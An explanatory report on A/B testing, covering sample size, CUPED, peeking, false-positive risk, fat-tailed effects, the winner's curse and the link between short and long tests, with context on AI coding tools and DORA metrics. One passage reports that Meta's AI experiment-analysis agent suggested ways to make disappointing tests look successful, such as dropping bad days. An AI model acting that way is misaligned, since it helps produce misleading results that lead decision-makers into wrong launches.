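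This can be consistent with the higher throughput in DORA's 2025 survey, because DORA asks how quickly and how often changes go live, while Chen and Stratton count finished tasks. A team that released the same work in smaller pieces would deploy more often without finishing more. Chen and Stratton's records are the better evidence of how much work gets done. They are not enough to tell whether AI makes live software fail more often, because the main results concern output, review and employment.

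Another widely repeated pair of figures comes from the software analytics company Faros AI, which reported that developers who use AI daily complete 21% more tasks and merge 98% more code changes. Insoftex's *The State of Engineering Teams in 2026* wrongly credits these figures to DORA's 2025 report. Faros AI presents them as its own in *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, and had published them two months before DORA's report appeared, along with a finding that companies' overall delivery did not improve.

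Insoftex also gives DORA's 2025 sample as more than 39,000 people, about eight times the real number. That figure is the total for the first ten reports combined (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2024, *DORA Accelerate State of DevOps 2024 Report*). Insoftex also writes that throughput fell, but the 2025 survey found the opposite.

Gains can be spread unevenly even when the average rises. CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for software teams, analysed more than 28 million of these runs for its 2026 report. Average activity rose by 59% in a year, but almost all of the increase came from the busiest 5% of teams, according to daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*.

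Some companies have strengthened their safeguards as the volume of code grows. At the music service Spotify, AI more than doubled the code changes programmers merged each month. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the company then reviewed its controls and changed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity.

*The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) was still the latest report listed on DORA's website in July 2026. It explains how to estimate the financial return on AI tools and takes its evidence on software delivery from the 2025 survey. It calls the cost of extra failures an "instability tax" and illustrates it with a company that goes from 50 deployments a year to 56 while its change fail rate rises from 5% to 6%. Failed deployments rise from 2.5 a year to 3.36. If each causes four hours of downtime at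 $100,000 an hour, the increase costs $344,000, the figure quoted in InfoQ's *New DORA Report Claims Strong Engineering Foundations Drive AI Return on Investment* (2026).

DORA assumed the rise from 5% to 6% for this example and warns readers to treat the whole calculation as highly uncertain. The 5% starting rate is also optimistic, since more than 60% of respondents to the 2025 survey reported a change fail rate above 8%.

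## How does an online experiment measure a change?

The shop wants to compare the same customers with and without the new button, but each customer gets only one version. An A/B test therefore compares two groups of customers. Random assignment makes the control group's behavior a good substitute for what the treatment group would have done without the button.

### Why random assignment shows cause

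If customers chose their own button, keen shoppers might be more likely to pick the new one, and comparing the two groups would raise the same problem of hidden causes as DORA's surveys. For example, customers of Microsoft's subscription software Office 365 who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel, according to the textbook chapter *Introduction and Motivation*. This is because heavy users run into more faults and are also less likely to leave. It is easier to mistake such a correlation for cause and effect when it involves a feature one likes.

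Y(1) is what a customer would spend with the new button, and Y(0) is what the same customer would spend with the old one. The effect of the button is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over all customers, but the shop sees only one of the two values for each person. If the shop assigns the buttons at random, the control group, which sees the old button, is a random sample of all customers, so its average spending estimates the average of Y(0). In the same way, the average spending of the treatment group, which sees the new button, estimates the average of Y(1). The difference between the two groups' averages therefore estimates the effect.

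This works even for influences the shop has never measured, such as income or mood, because a random number is unrelated to all of them. Holidays and rivals' sales affect both groups at once, so they don't bias the comparison. The method assumes that one customer's button doesn't affect what another customer buys, which is reasonable for a checkout page but often false on social networks and marketplaces.

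### Choosing what counts as a win

Revenue is an unreliable deciding metric because a company can easily raise it for the length of a test. Suppose a search engine adds another advertisement to every page, which immediately raises revenue per visit by 5% but annoys users enough that visits fall by 1% each month. A two-week test would show a revenue gain of nearly 5%. After five months, visits would be down by about 5%, and revenue would be slightly lower than before the change and still falling. Profit has the same weakness, since raising prices can increase it for a while.

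The metric that decides a test therefore has to respond within a week or two and also predict what the company wants in the long run. Bing combines revenue with measures of users' experience, such as the number of visits per user. In 2012 it tested longer headlines on advertisements, which raised revenue by 12%. Bing could treat this as a success because the measures of users' experience did not get significantly worse. *Introduction and Motivation* recommends a single metric, which can be a weighted combination of several goals. To choose the weights, a company has to decide in advance how much lost use it would accept for an extra dollar, but the test cannot determine the right weights.

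Microsoft's teams typically compute hundreds of metrics for an experiment but use only a handful to decide whether to ship, according to *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017). Some of the others are guardrail metrics. A common one for Bing and the MSN home page is page load time. Most new features slow a page slightly, so teams accept a small increase in load time but generally not a large one.

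Teams also have to work out why a metric moved. In one MSN test, links opened in a new tab for the treatment group, and the home page's average loading time rose by 8.3%, although the page was no slower. The control group often returned to the home page with the back button, and it loaded quickly because the browser had kept a copy. The treatment group still had the page open in the old tab, so these quick loads were missing from their average.

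In another test, MSN moved a block of links higher up the page. Clicks on the block rose by 74%, but the number of times people saw it rose by 200%, so its click rate fell by 40%. Revenue also rose, and Microsoft judged the change a success, but a team that relied on the click rate would have rejected it.

### How many customers a test needs

Even if the new button did nothing, the two groups would rarely buy exactly the same amount. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the change has no effect. Teams usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 5%. They also usually aim for a statistical power of 80%, which means an 80% probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it is real.

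Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, explain a simple rule for the number of customers this requires. Let n be the number in each group, σ² the variance of the metric (how much it differs from one customer to another), and δ the smallest effect the team wants to detect. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between the two averages varies by chance, is:

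SE = σ√(2/n)

A positive result is significant at the 5% level if the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. If the true effect is δ, the observed difference will be greater than δ − 0.84 SE in 80% of tests. The test has 80% power when these two points are the same:

1.96 SE = δ − 0.84 SE, so δ = 2.8 SE

Substituting the formula for SE and solving for n gives:

n = 2 × 2.8² × σ²/δ² = 15.68σ²/δ² ≈ 16σ²/δ²

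Suppose 5% of the shop's customers buy something, and the shop wants to detect a rise to 5.25%. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), so σ² is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The effect δ is 0.0025.

n ≈ 16 × 0.0475 / 0.0025² = 121,600

The shop needs about 121,600 customers in each group, or 243,200 altogether. Because the formula squares δ, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many customers. The last column below assumes that 20,000 new customers enter the test each day.

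| Rise to detect | Relative increase | Customers per group | Length of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 5.5% | 10% | 30,400 | 3 days |
| 5% to 5.25% | 5% | 121,600 | 12 days |
| 5% to 5.1% | 2% | 760,000 | 76 days |
| 5% to 5.05% | 1% | 3,040,000 | 304 days |

The same limits apply to guardrail metrics. If a test is only large enough to detect a 5% change, a guardrail that appears steady could still have become 1% worse, and rare harms are even harder to detect.

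Significant results from small tests usually exaggerate the effect. In 2023, Biswas, Abell and Chacko reported that rounding the corners of elements on a website raised the click rate by 55%, based on 919 visits. With so few visits, the measured increase had to be at least roughly 50% to be significant, even if the true effect was much smaller.

In *Power Analysis is Essential*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) compared square and rounded buttons on three other websites, with between 1.9 and 2.9 million users each. Clicks were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73% higher with rounded buttons, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Differences in the sites and buttons seem unlikely to explain why the original effect was about a hundred times larger. The combined estimate from the new tests was 0.2%, and even these tests were too small to detect an effect of that size reliably.

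### Using what customers did before the test

A company can also make a test more precise without adding customers. Much of the variation between customers existed before the test began, since some shop every week and others once a year. *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2013) introduced CUPED, a method that uses customers' earlier behaviour to remove some of this variation.

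Suppose the treatment group spends $0.90 more per customer than the control group during the test, but had also spent $1 more per customer in the month before. The new button can't have caused the earlier difference. If customers who spend an extra dollar one month tend to spend an extra 60 cents the next, the shop should have expected a gap of $0.60 anyway. It subtracts this and gets an adjusted effect of $0.30:

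adjusted effect = (Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀) − θ(X̄₁ − X̄₀)

Here Ȳ is a group's average spending during the test, X̄ is its average spending beforehand, and θ is the 0.60. The subscript 1 marks the treatment group and 0 the control group. The adjustment favours neither group on average, because with random assignment their earlier spending differs only by chance.

*Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (2026) derives the best value of θ, which is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. With this value, the share of the variance that remains is 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between customers' behaviour before and during the test. With a correlation of 0.7, 51% of the variance remains, so the shop needs about 62,000 customers per group instead of 121,600. With a correlation of 0.3, 91% remains and the shop gains little. CUPED also can't help with new customers, because they have no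 earlier data. *Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests* (2025) notes that many experiments have no earlier data or only data unrelated to the metric.

### Stopping early and measuring too much

The 5% threshold is valid when the team compares the groups once, at a time set in advance. Suppose the new button has no effect, but the team checks the result at ten evenly spaced points and stops as soon as it sees a significant difference. The chance of a false result is then about 19%, because the gap between the groups drifts up and down at random and each check is another chance to find it large enough to count as significant.

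The simplest remedy is to choose the length of the test beforehand and judge the result only at the end, unless the change is clearly doing harm. Teams that want to decide sooner can use methods designed to keep the risk at 5% however often they look. Optimizely, which sells testing software, provides one. The choice of method can change the result, so a team should also make it in advance, as Kohavi and colleagues did. On one of the rounded-button tests, the ordinary calculation gave a p-value of 0.20 and Optimizely's gave 0.08.

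Running a test again after each adjustment also gives a useless idea more chances to appear successful. In a study of 21,220 Bing experiments listed by Microsoft's experimentation project, ExP, the process took 42 days on average and included several runs of one or two weeks. The repeats were worthwhile because they often followed a run that had revealed a real problem, but they make the final p-value less reliable.

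Measuring many things creates a similar problem. If a team compares 20 unrelated metrics and the button affects none of them, the probability that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Dividing the 5% threshold by 20 would keep the overall risk below 5%, but the team would then need almost twice as many customers for the same power. Choosing one deciding metric beforehand avoids the need for most of those extra customers.

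In *The Imperfections of A/B Testing*, Kohavi (2024) replies to critics that these are mistakes in using the method and that statisticians already know how to correct them. This is true, but a correction for 20 comparisons works only if the team discloses all 20.

### When the groups are the wrong size

Software faults can also ruin a test. They often show up as groups of unexpected sizes, which practitioners call a sample ratio mismatch. Suppose the shop assigns customers equally, but its records show 121,600 in the control group and 119,600 in the treatment group. Although the gap is small, chance would produce one that large only about once in 20,000 tests.

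The 2,000 customers may be missing because the new page crashes on some old phones before it can record the visit. If none of them would have bought anything, leaving them out would raise the treatment group's measured purchase rate from 5% to 5.08%, and the shop would see an improvement even if the button had no effect on anyone else.

Biswas, Abell and Chacko also compared Google advertisements with curved and sharp corners. They planned an equal split, but the curved ones appeared 65,495 times and the sharp ones 83,331 times. The probability of such an uneven split by chance is about 1 in 10^460. The researchers acknowledged that the assignment was not random, because Google shows advertisements to people who are likely to click on them.

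The Wikimedia Foundation, which funds Wikipedia, had a similar problem when it tested rounded corners on a box asking for donations. Its staff found the estimated effect, a 15% decrease, implausible. An outside statistician noticed that the treatment group's share of the data had varied between 50% and 100% because of a bug. Checking for a mismatch is simple, but finding its cause can be much harder. A paper listed by ExP compares a mismatch to a fever, which can be a symptom of many illnesses.

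### Why a significant win can still be false

Teams calculate a p-value by assuming that the change does nothing, so a p-value of 5% does not mean that a win has a 5% chance of being false. To estimate that chance, they also need to know how often their ideas work.

Suppose a company tests 10,000 ideas, of which 8% truly work. With 80% power, its tests detect 640 of the 800 good ideas. The other 9,200 do nothing, but 2.5% of them, or 230, still appear to win. (The threshold is 5%, but half of the false results are apparent losses.) The company therefore has 870 apparent wins, and 230 of them, or 26%, are false. In general, if s is the share of ideas that work:

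false-positive risk = 0.025(1 − s) / [0.025(1 − s) + power × s]

Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer calculate this risk for success rates that several companies have reported. The 8% in the example comes from Airbnb's search team.

| Share of ideas that work | False wins at 80% power | False wins at 50% power | False wins at 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 5.9% | 9.1% | 20.0% |
| 20% | 11.1% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
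| 10% | 22.0% | 31.0% | 52.9% |
| 8% | 26.4% | 36.5% | 59.0% |

Low power makes a win less believable because good ideas produce fewer wins while useless ones produce just as many. GuessTheTest, a website that shares test results, reported that a new page raised a site's success rate by 337%. Twelve of 75 visitors responded to the new page, compared with 3 of 82 for the old one, with a p-value of 0.009. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer calculate that the test had only 3% power to detect a 10% improvement. If real improvements are about that size, a win in such a test is false 63% of the time, even at a company where a third of ideas work.

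These percentages are rough, because no company knows for certain which of its ideas worked. The calculation also assumes that every idea either has no effect or helps by a fixed amount, while real effects probably range from slightly harmful to slightly helpful. Kohavi argues that if a test has enough power, most false wins are changes with almost no effect. Shipping one adds code to maintain but probably does little damage to the metric.

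Airbnb's search team lowered its significance threshold from 5% to 1%. In the example above, this would reduce the share of false wins from 26% to about 7%, but each test would need about 1.5 times as many customers to keep the same power. Repeating every winning test at the 5% threshold instead would reduce the share to about 1%, though a fifth of the good ideas would fail the second time.

Unusually large wins are especially suspect. At Microsoft, Kohavi's team investigated every improvement above 5% and found a mistake about 90% of the time. Even when an improvement is real, its measured gain tends to be too large, because luck helps an idea pass the threshold. Bing therefore reduced the gains it credited to winning tests by 20%, which Kohavi says matched its overall results well.

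### AI analysts and simulated users

Companies now use AI agents to analyse experiments. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026), in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, describe one at Meta. A language model selects which procedures to run, but ordinary code calculates every figure in the agent's reports to prevent made-up numbers. Almost half of the requests were only for results. The agent could also investigate faults, and it once found in ten minutes that a metric was counting some data twice, which the team thinks would otherwise have taken a day.

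In several sessions, the agent also suggested ways to make a disappointing test look successful, such as leaving out bad days. Some employees asked for this kind of help, including one who asked whether the result was significant in any seven-day period. Even if a change has no effect, a four-week test has a 19% chance of showing a significant result in at least one of its four separate weeks, and checking overlapping periods raises that chance further. Analysts' limited time used to restrict such searches, but the agent answers in seconds.

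Meta now audits finished sessions for these searches. Daley and colleagues want launch decisions to depend on the metrics, success criteria and duration a team chose before the test began. They do not report how often the agent gave bad advice or whether the audits reduced it, so their paper is better evidence that the problem exists than that Meta has solved it.

Some researchers replace the users with language models, which is cheaper and avoids showing bad designs to real customers. One system, AgentA/B, sent 1,000 simulated shoppers to Amazon's website. A change to the page's filters affected the simulated shoppers in the same direction as it affected people, but the simulated shoppers explored the site differently.

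Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), three Spotify researchers, checked the size of such effects in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, using old headline tests from the news site Upworthy. They chose 417 tests in which one headline was a question and the other was not, then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to predict how often people would click on each. Among real readers, questions lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points. The model predicted a fall of 0.045 points, 39% of the actual size.

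The researchers then used results from other Upworthy tests to learn how the model's predictions related to people's clicks, and corrected the predictions accordingly. They write that their more flexible corrections closed the gap. The corrected falls were 0.079 and 0.072 points, still only about two-thirds of the human effect, although the remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

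Adding more simulated users does not remove this kind of error. A company could easily generate the 121,600 per group that the sample-size rule requires, or a hundred times as many, but it would only get a more precise estimate of how the model responds. To learn how people respond, it has to assume that the model's answers capture everything about the change that affects people, and that those answers relate to people's behaviour in the same way in the new test as in the old ones.

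Persson and colleagues point out that a company can partly check these assumptions on past experiments, but cannot confirm them for a new kind of change without results from real people. Simulation would also save the most on new kinds of change. They suggest adding a small test on real people, and making it larger when the change is less familiar or a wrong decision would have worse consequences.

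## What do companies gain from testing many ideas?

People who build software are poor at predicting which of their ideas will work. *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009), quoted in *Real-world experiments*, reports that in well-designed tests, only about a third of the changes meant to improve a key metric did so. According to slides by Dmitriev (2016), another third made no significant difference, and the remaining third made things significantly worse. The success rate was lower at Bing, where years of work had already used up many of the easy gains.

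Other companies report even lower rates, but they don't all count the same thing.

| Where | Share of ideas that succeed | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | The change improves the key metric it was meant to improve |
| Bing | 15% | The same, in a product that is already well optimised |
| Google Ads | 10% | The test leads to a change in the business |
| Booking.com, Netflix | 10% | The company believes the change truly improved its deciding metric |
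| Airbnb search | 8% | The same, with a 1% significance threshold and repeats of borderline results |

Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, who collected most of these figures, call them ballpark estimates. A low rate can mean that a company has poor ideas, but also that it has a mature product or a strict threshold. The share of tests that win also differs from the share of ideas that work, and Kohavi gives a formula for converting one into the other:

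share that work = (share that win − 0.025) / (power − 0.025)

If 10% of tests win and their power is 80%, about 9.7% of ideas work. If the power is only 50%, about 16% do.

A low success rate alone doesn't show poor judgment, since an idea with a one-in-ten chance of success can be well worth testing when the test takes little effort. Experts can also be quite good at predicting typical results. Before the large tests of rounded buttons had finished, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues asked people who had worked on more than ten A/B tests to guess the effect. The median guess of the 87 respondents was a 0.1% increase in clicks, close to the eventual estimate of 0.2%. Picking out the rare idea that will have a large effect seems to be much harder.

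### The headline that waited six months

In 2012 a Microsoft employee suggested a new way to display ad headlines on Bing. The change would take an engineer only a few days, but it was one of hundreds of proposals and managers gave it a low priority. More than six months passed before an engineer noticed how little code it required and launched a test.

Within hours, revenue rose so much that it set off an alarm for results that seem too good to be true, but the gain was real. Kohavi and Thomke value the 12% increase at more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. At that rate, the delay cost Microsoft about $50 million.

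Bing also spent more than $25 million to show content from Facebook and Twitter beside its search results, with a negligible effect on engagement and revenue. In these two cases, neither the managers' ranking nor the cost of the work predicted its value.

Tests can also improve an idea or show how much to spend on it. When Bing added extra links to advertisements, revenue rose but user metrics got worse, probably because the advertisements took up more space. Bing then showed fewer advertisements per search, which removed the harm and still left a gain of tens of millions of dollars a year. In other tests, engineers deliberately slowed Bing down and found that each tenth of a second changed revenue by 0.6%, or about $18 million a year. Managers could then work out how many people to assign to making Bing faster.

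In *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2013) estimate that testing added hundreds of millions of dollars to Bing's annual revenue and saved similar amounts by stopping harmful features, some of which had excited important people at the company. These estimates come from the people who built the testing system.

### When a few ideas carry most of the value

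Kohavi and Thomke write that Bing's tested changes together raised revenue per search by 10% to 25% a year. The headline change alone therefore equaled about half the gain in a good year and exceeded the entire gain in a poor one. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) examine how a company should test its ideas when a few of them produce much of the gain. With many ideas and a limited number of users, the company must choose between testing a few ideas on many users each and testing many ideas on fewer users each.

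What companies gain from testing many ideas depends on how quickly large effects become rare. In the model, the chance that an idea's effect is larger than x falls in proportion to x^−α once x is large. If α is 3, effects above ten times a given size are a thousand times rarer than effects above that size. If α is 1.15, they are only about 14 times rarer, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail.

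A 2018 draft of the paper estimated α from about 1,500 Bing experiments, averaging nearly 20 million users each. The main metric was the share of searches in which users found what they were looking for. The researchers left out tests that showed signs of technical faults, because a broken test can look like a huge success.

Most effects were tiny. The middle half of the results spanned 0.036%, while the best was a gain of 1.5%. The estimate of α was 1.15, and *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) later used 1.31. The newsletter *The inequality of A/B testing* quotes a further draft, in which the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the gains. The average idea did slight harm, so shipping every idea would have made Bing worse.

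A rough calculation shows why α matters. Suppose a company ships only results that stand far above the noise. The noise in a test with n users is proportional to σ/√n, so the test reliably finds effects larger than some multiple k of that. Adding up the value of all the effects above this line gives:

value of a test ∝ ∫ δ × δ^−(α+1) dδ, from kσ/√n to infinity, ∝ n^((α−1)/2)

When α is 3, the exponent is 1, so doubling the number of users doubles the value of the test. When α is smaller, doubling the users less than doubles the value, so the company gains more by testing two ideas, each on half of its users.

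| α | One test with twice the users | Two tests with half the users each |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 1.05 times the value | 1.90 times the value |
| 3 | 2.00 times | 1.00 times |
| 4 | 2.83 times | 0.71 times |

When the distribution of ideas' effects has a fat tail, even a fairly small test will detect the few ideas that matter most, and extra users mainly help to find small effects that add little. If Bing tested 20% more ideas with the same total number of users, this formula predicts about 18% more value. The full model gives 18.49% in the 2018 draft and 17.05% in the later draft.

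These figures depend on the extra ideas being as good as the ones Bing already tests. The researchers suggest getting the extra ideas by no longer screening ideas before testing, but if the screening works at all, the ideas it rejects will be worse on average.

Even the "small" tests here have millions of users. At Bing, tests on one to five million users would capture much of the value of a test on 20 million. This doesn't justify tests with fewer than a hundred visitors per group, like the one on GuessTheTest. Smaller tests also need a stricter threshold.

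The right threshold also depends on the cost of shipping. For a typical Bing test, Azevedo and colleagues (2019) calculate that if shipping costs nothing, the company should ship any change with a measured gain of at least 0.47 standard errors, far below the usual 1.96. If shipping costs as much as a 0.01% loss in quality, the threshold rises to 2.39. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) builds on this work and likewise criticizes ordinary significance tests for ignoring both effect size and opportunity cost.

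When α is above 3 and users are scarce, a company should instead choose a few ideas and test each on many users. Large successes are so rare in this case that a small test seldom produces a result strong enough to change the company's decision. This may apply to some of Bing's goals, because the estimates of α were 4 and 3.79 for two measures of long-run engagement, which Bing's engineers consider more important.

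But those two estimates are weak. For the first measure, results varied from test to test by 0.158%, the same as the average standard error, so chance could account for nearly all the variation. The case for many small tests is therefore much stronger for quick metrics than for slower ones. Other researchers have found fat tails at Facebook and eBay, but Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying Bing's estimate to smaller or newer products.

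### Do start-ups that test grow faster?

Koning, Hasan and Chatterji (2022) studied start-ups in *Experimentation and Start-up Performance*. Their 2019 working paper describes a sample of 35,000 start-ups around the world, with weekly data from 2015 to 2018. Only 7.6% used A/B testing tools at the beginning, and 16.75% adopted them over time.

Companies adopted the tools at different times, so the researchers could make the same kind of comparison that Chen and Stratton made for AI tools. This comparison rules out lasting differences between companies as an explanation.

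In the working paper, adoption was associated with a persistent 11% increase in page views and a 9% to 18% higher rate of new product introductions. The published version reports 30% to 100% higher performance after a year of use. The size of the benefit therefore depends heavily on how researchers measure it and how long they wait.

Adopters were also more likely to have extreme results, with more weeks over 100,000 page views and more weeks with none. Younger adopters failed sooner, while older ones were more likely to grow large. Koning and colleagues count faster failure as a benefit because founders who learn that an idea is hopeless can move on to a better one. This is plausible, but we can't tell from a lack of page views whether the founders were right to give up.

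The main weakness is that nobody assigned the tools at random. A start-up might buy one just after raising money or hiring an experienced product manager, and either could increase its traffic even if it ran no tests. Comparing a company with its own past does not rule out the effects of other changes that happened when it adopted the tool. Such errors can be large. Kohavi and Thomke describe a study at Yahoo that estimated, without random assignment, that advertisements raised searches for a brand by at least 871%. A controlled experiment put the increase at 5.4%.

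The failures are some evidence against the simplest version of this objection. If companies merely adopted testing tools when they were already growing, young companies that adopted them should fail less often than those that didn't. However, some struggling companies may have tried testing as a last resort. The data also show only whether a company had a testing tool, not whether it ran good tests and acted on them.

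The size of the effect is hard to judge too. Airbnb's search team raised bookings by 6% with 250 tests over a year and a half, far less than 30% in one year. Start-ups probably have more obvious faults to fix, and Koning and colleagues argue that start-ups use tests for large decisions as well as small ones. An effect this large could also mean that something besides testing helped the adopters. The study is some evidence that testing helps start-ups, but founders can't use it to estimate how much growth to expect.

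### Why the gains do not add up

*The inequality of A/B testing* recounts a story its author has heard, in some version, from every team that tests websites. A team runs 100 tests, ships 23 changes, and adds up the gains to claim a 28% improvement in sales per visit. An executive replies that sales per visit are slightly lower than last year. The team blames the market and competitors, and it may be partly right, but its total was probably too high.

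The cause is the winner's curse, the tendency of winning tests to exaggerate gains. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas and 8% of them work, as on Airbnb's search team. Each good idea raises sales by 0.28%, and each test has a standard error of 0.1% and 80% power. On average, the company gets 64 real wins and 23 false ones.

| | Number of wins | Average measured gain | Total measured gain | Total true gain |
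|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good ideas | 64 | 0.315% | 20.2% | 17.9% |
| Useless ideas | 23 | 0.234% | 5.4% | 0% |
| All wins | 87 | 0.294% | 25.5% | 17.9% |

The company would claim 43% more than it had gained, even with well-run tests. Kessler warns in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, a paper from Amazon, that such overestimates can also lead a company to fund the wrong teams. For example, a team that runs many weak tests could appear more productive than one that runs a few reliable tests.

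Companies can correct for this by using their past tests to estimate how much of a typical win is luck. Bing's 20% reduction was a simple version. Azevedo and colleagues (2019) describe a method that adjusts each result separately. When the distribution of effects has a fat tail, the method shrinks small gains drastically and very large ones hardly at all, because a very large gain is more likely to be a real outlier than a lucky draw. The method assumes that the test worked properly, so a company still has to check for bugs first. Kessler's correction likewise works only if the company starts with a correct idea of how effects are distributed, before it sees the result.

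Another method randomly splits each past test into two smaller ones and measures how well the first result predicts the second. Luck in one half doesn't carry over to the other, so the prediction shows how much of a measured gain to believe.

These corrections reduce the benefits of testing but don't eliminate them. In the example, the company still gains 17.9%, provided the improvements last. Shipping all 1,000 ideas would have gained it slightly more, 22.4%, but only because the example contains no harmful ideas, whereas about a third of the ideas at Microsoft were harmful.

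### How typical are the famous successes?

The Bing headline change made more money than any other idea in Bing's history, so it is a poor guide to what another test will bring. Companies and consultants also have more reason to publicise a 12% gain than a year of flat results. In Optimizely's survey of 808 companies, about half said that experimentation had raised their revenue by 10% over time, but companies that answer a testing vendor's survey may well be more enthusiastic about testing than most.

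Gains are usually much smaller in collections that include ordinary tests. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues cite a review of 1,001 experiments on the Analytics Toolkit platform, in which the median gain was 0.1% and the average 2.1%. The gap is consistent with a few large results pulling up the average, though some of those results may be errors or luck.

The Bing study partly answers the objection, because its researchers did not choose tests for their success. It supports the claim that rare wins can account for most of the value, but their rarity also makes testing a gamble for smaller companies. If one idea in 50 is a major success, a company that tests 50 ideas a year has a 36% chance of finding none. Another company with equally good ideas might find two and be written up as a case study.

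Claims about whole companies deserve even more caution. Kohavi and Thomke say tested improvements were the major reason for Bing's profits and for its share of US computer searches growing from 8% in 2009 to 23%. They know the company well, and one of them ran its experiments, but this is still an informed opinion because Bing can't be compared with a version of itself that didn't test.

### Do tests favour small changes?

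If a company rewards employees for winning tests, they have good reason to choose small changes over new kinds of product. A new link colour takes minutes to build and two weeks to test, while a new kind of product may take a year to build, and users may dislike it until they get used to it.

Large changes are also harder to test. Kohavi and Thomke point out that if each new feature has a 10% chance of a serious bug, a change with seven new features has a 52% chance of containing at least one. They recommend simple experiments and argue that most progress online comes from hundreds or thousands of minor improvements. Critics could agree that companies that test heavily progress this way, and still ask whether those companies have stopped trying larger changes.

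Small changes can be valuable, as the Bing headline showed. Slightly darker text colours on Bing were worth more than $10 million a year. Microsoft's own designers doubted that result, so the company confirmed it on 32 million users. Companies can also test large changes. Netflix says that it tested a complete redesign of its interface. Start-ups that adopted testing also had a higher rate of new products, which is some evidence that small tests do not crowd out larger ideas. But that study counted new products without showing how ambitious they were, and start-ups may be bolder than established companies anyway.

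Koning and colleagues quote LinkedIn's Ya Xu, who says the company tests a drastic change to learn how it will perform. LinkedIn may go ahead even if the change first does worse than the old version, because it expects to improve the new one through further tests. This protects large projects from an early bad result, but the decision then rests on managers' confidence in the idea, and tests often prove that kind of judgement wrong.

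In Azevedo and colleagues' model, when a few successes produce most of the value, a company should look for bolder ideas, which are worse on average but more likely to be exceptional, because it can discard the failures after a test. Their data include only ideas that somebody proposed and built, so they cannot show whether Bing was too cautious.

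## Do short tests predict long-run effects?

Most A/B tests end within a few weeks, but companies want to know what a change will do over months or years. Sigerson and colleagues describe the typical problem of using a week of clicks, comments and return visits to predict how a new ranking algorithm will affect the number of daily users six months later. The specialists at their workshop largely agreed that early and late effects usually point in the same direction. The size of an effect is much less stable. Some effects also reverse, mainly when a company changes the quality of what it shows, pushes hard for revenue or changes its prices.

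### How often the direction holds

The best systematic evidence comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) re-examined 200 tests of the algorithms that personalise what subscribers see. For each of the 1,098 versions tested, they used the first 14 days of data to predict the effect over 63 days. The prediction would have led to the same launch decision as the full 63 days of data about 95% of the time.

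That sounds better than it is, because most versions did not deserve a launch on either measure. Zhang and colleagues also report that the two-month results supported 79% of the launches based on two weeks, and that the early predictions caught 65% of the versions that Netflix would have launched after two months. Together, the three figures imply roughly the following for every 1,000 versions:

| | Launch after two months | No launch after two months |
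|---|---|---|
| **Launch after two weeks** | 62 | 17 |
| **No launch after two weeks** | 34 | 887 |

A rule of never launching anything would therefore have matched the two-month decision about 90% of the time. None of the mistaken launches had a significantly harmful effect at two months, which is more reassuring. Zhang and colleagues argue that the extra speed is worth the missed successes. Netflix would need about 53% more tests to make up for them, and shorter tests could let it run up to four times as many. This assumes that Netflix has enough equally good ideas to test.

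The comparison also favours short tests because the 63-day average includes the 14 days used to predict it. Suppose a change raises viewing by 1% for two weeks and then lowers it by 0.2% for seven weeks. The 63-day average is still positive, at about 0.07%, although the change has lowered viewing since day 15.

Sigerson and colleagues also cite Microsoft researchers who looked in 2012 for experiments in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction, and found none. This is good evidence that such reversals are uncommon at Microsoft, but the researchers would not have counted an early gain that faded to nothing.

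### Effects that fade and effects that grow

People sometimes react to a change because it is new, and this novelty effect wears off. When Pinterest tested badges, small markers that draw attention to something in an app, the number of daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. The early result correctly showed that the badges were an improvement, but it made them look almost three times as valuable as they were.

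One platform at the workshop ignores the first few days of every test because of novelty effects. Other participants doubted that these effects change many decisions.

Leaving out the early data can also be a mistake, depending on what a company wants to measure. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) discusses tests of language models whose users have learned to avoid tasks that an older model did badly. If a new model does those tasks well, the benefit may not appear until people try them again, so the later data better reflect long-run performance. But if a company wants to compare two models on the same requests, the early data are more useful, because users have had less time to change what they ask.

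Effects on how often people return tend to grow slowly. Workshop participants said that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect follows a simple exponential curve, then:

effect on day t = final effect × (1 − 2^(−t/30))

The effect reaches 15% of its final size by day 7, 28% by day 14, and 88% by day 90. A two-week test would therefore greatly underestimate the long-run effect and might miss it, because detecting an effect at 28% of its final size takes about 13 times as many users as detecting the full effect.

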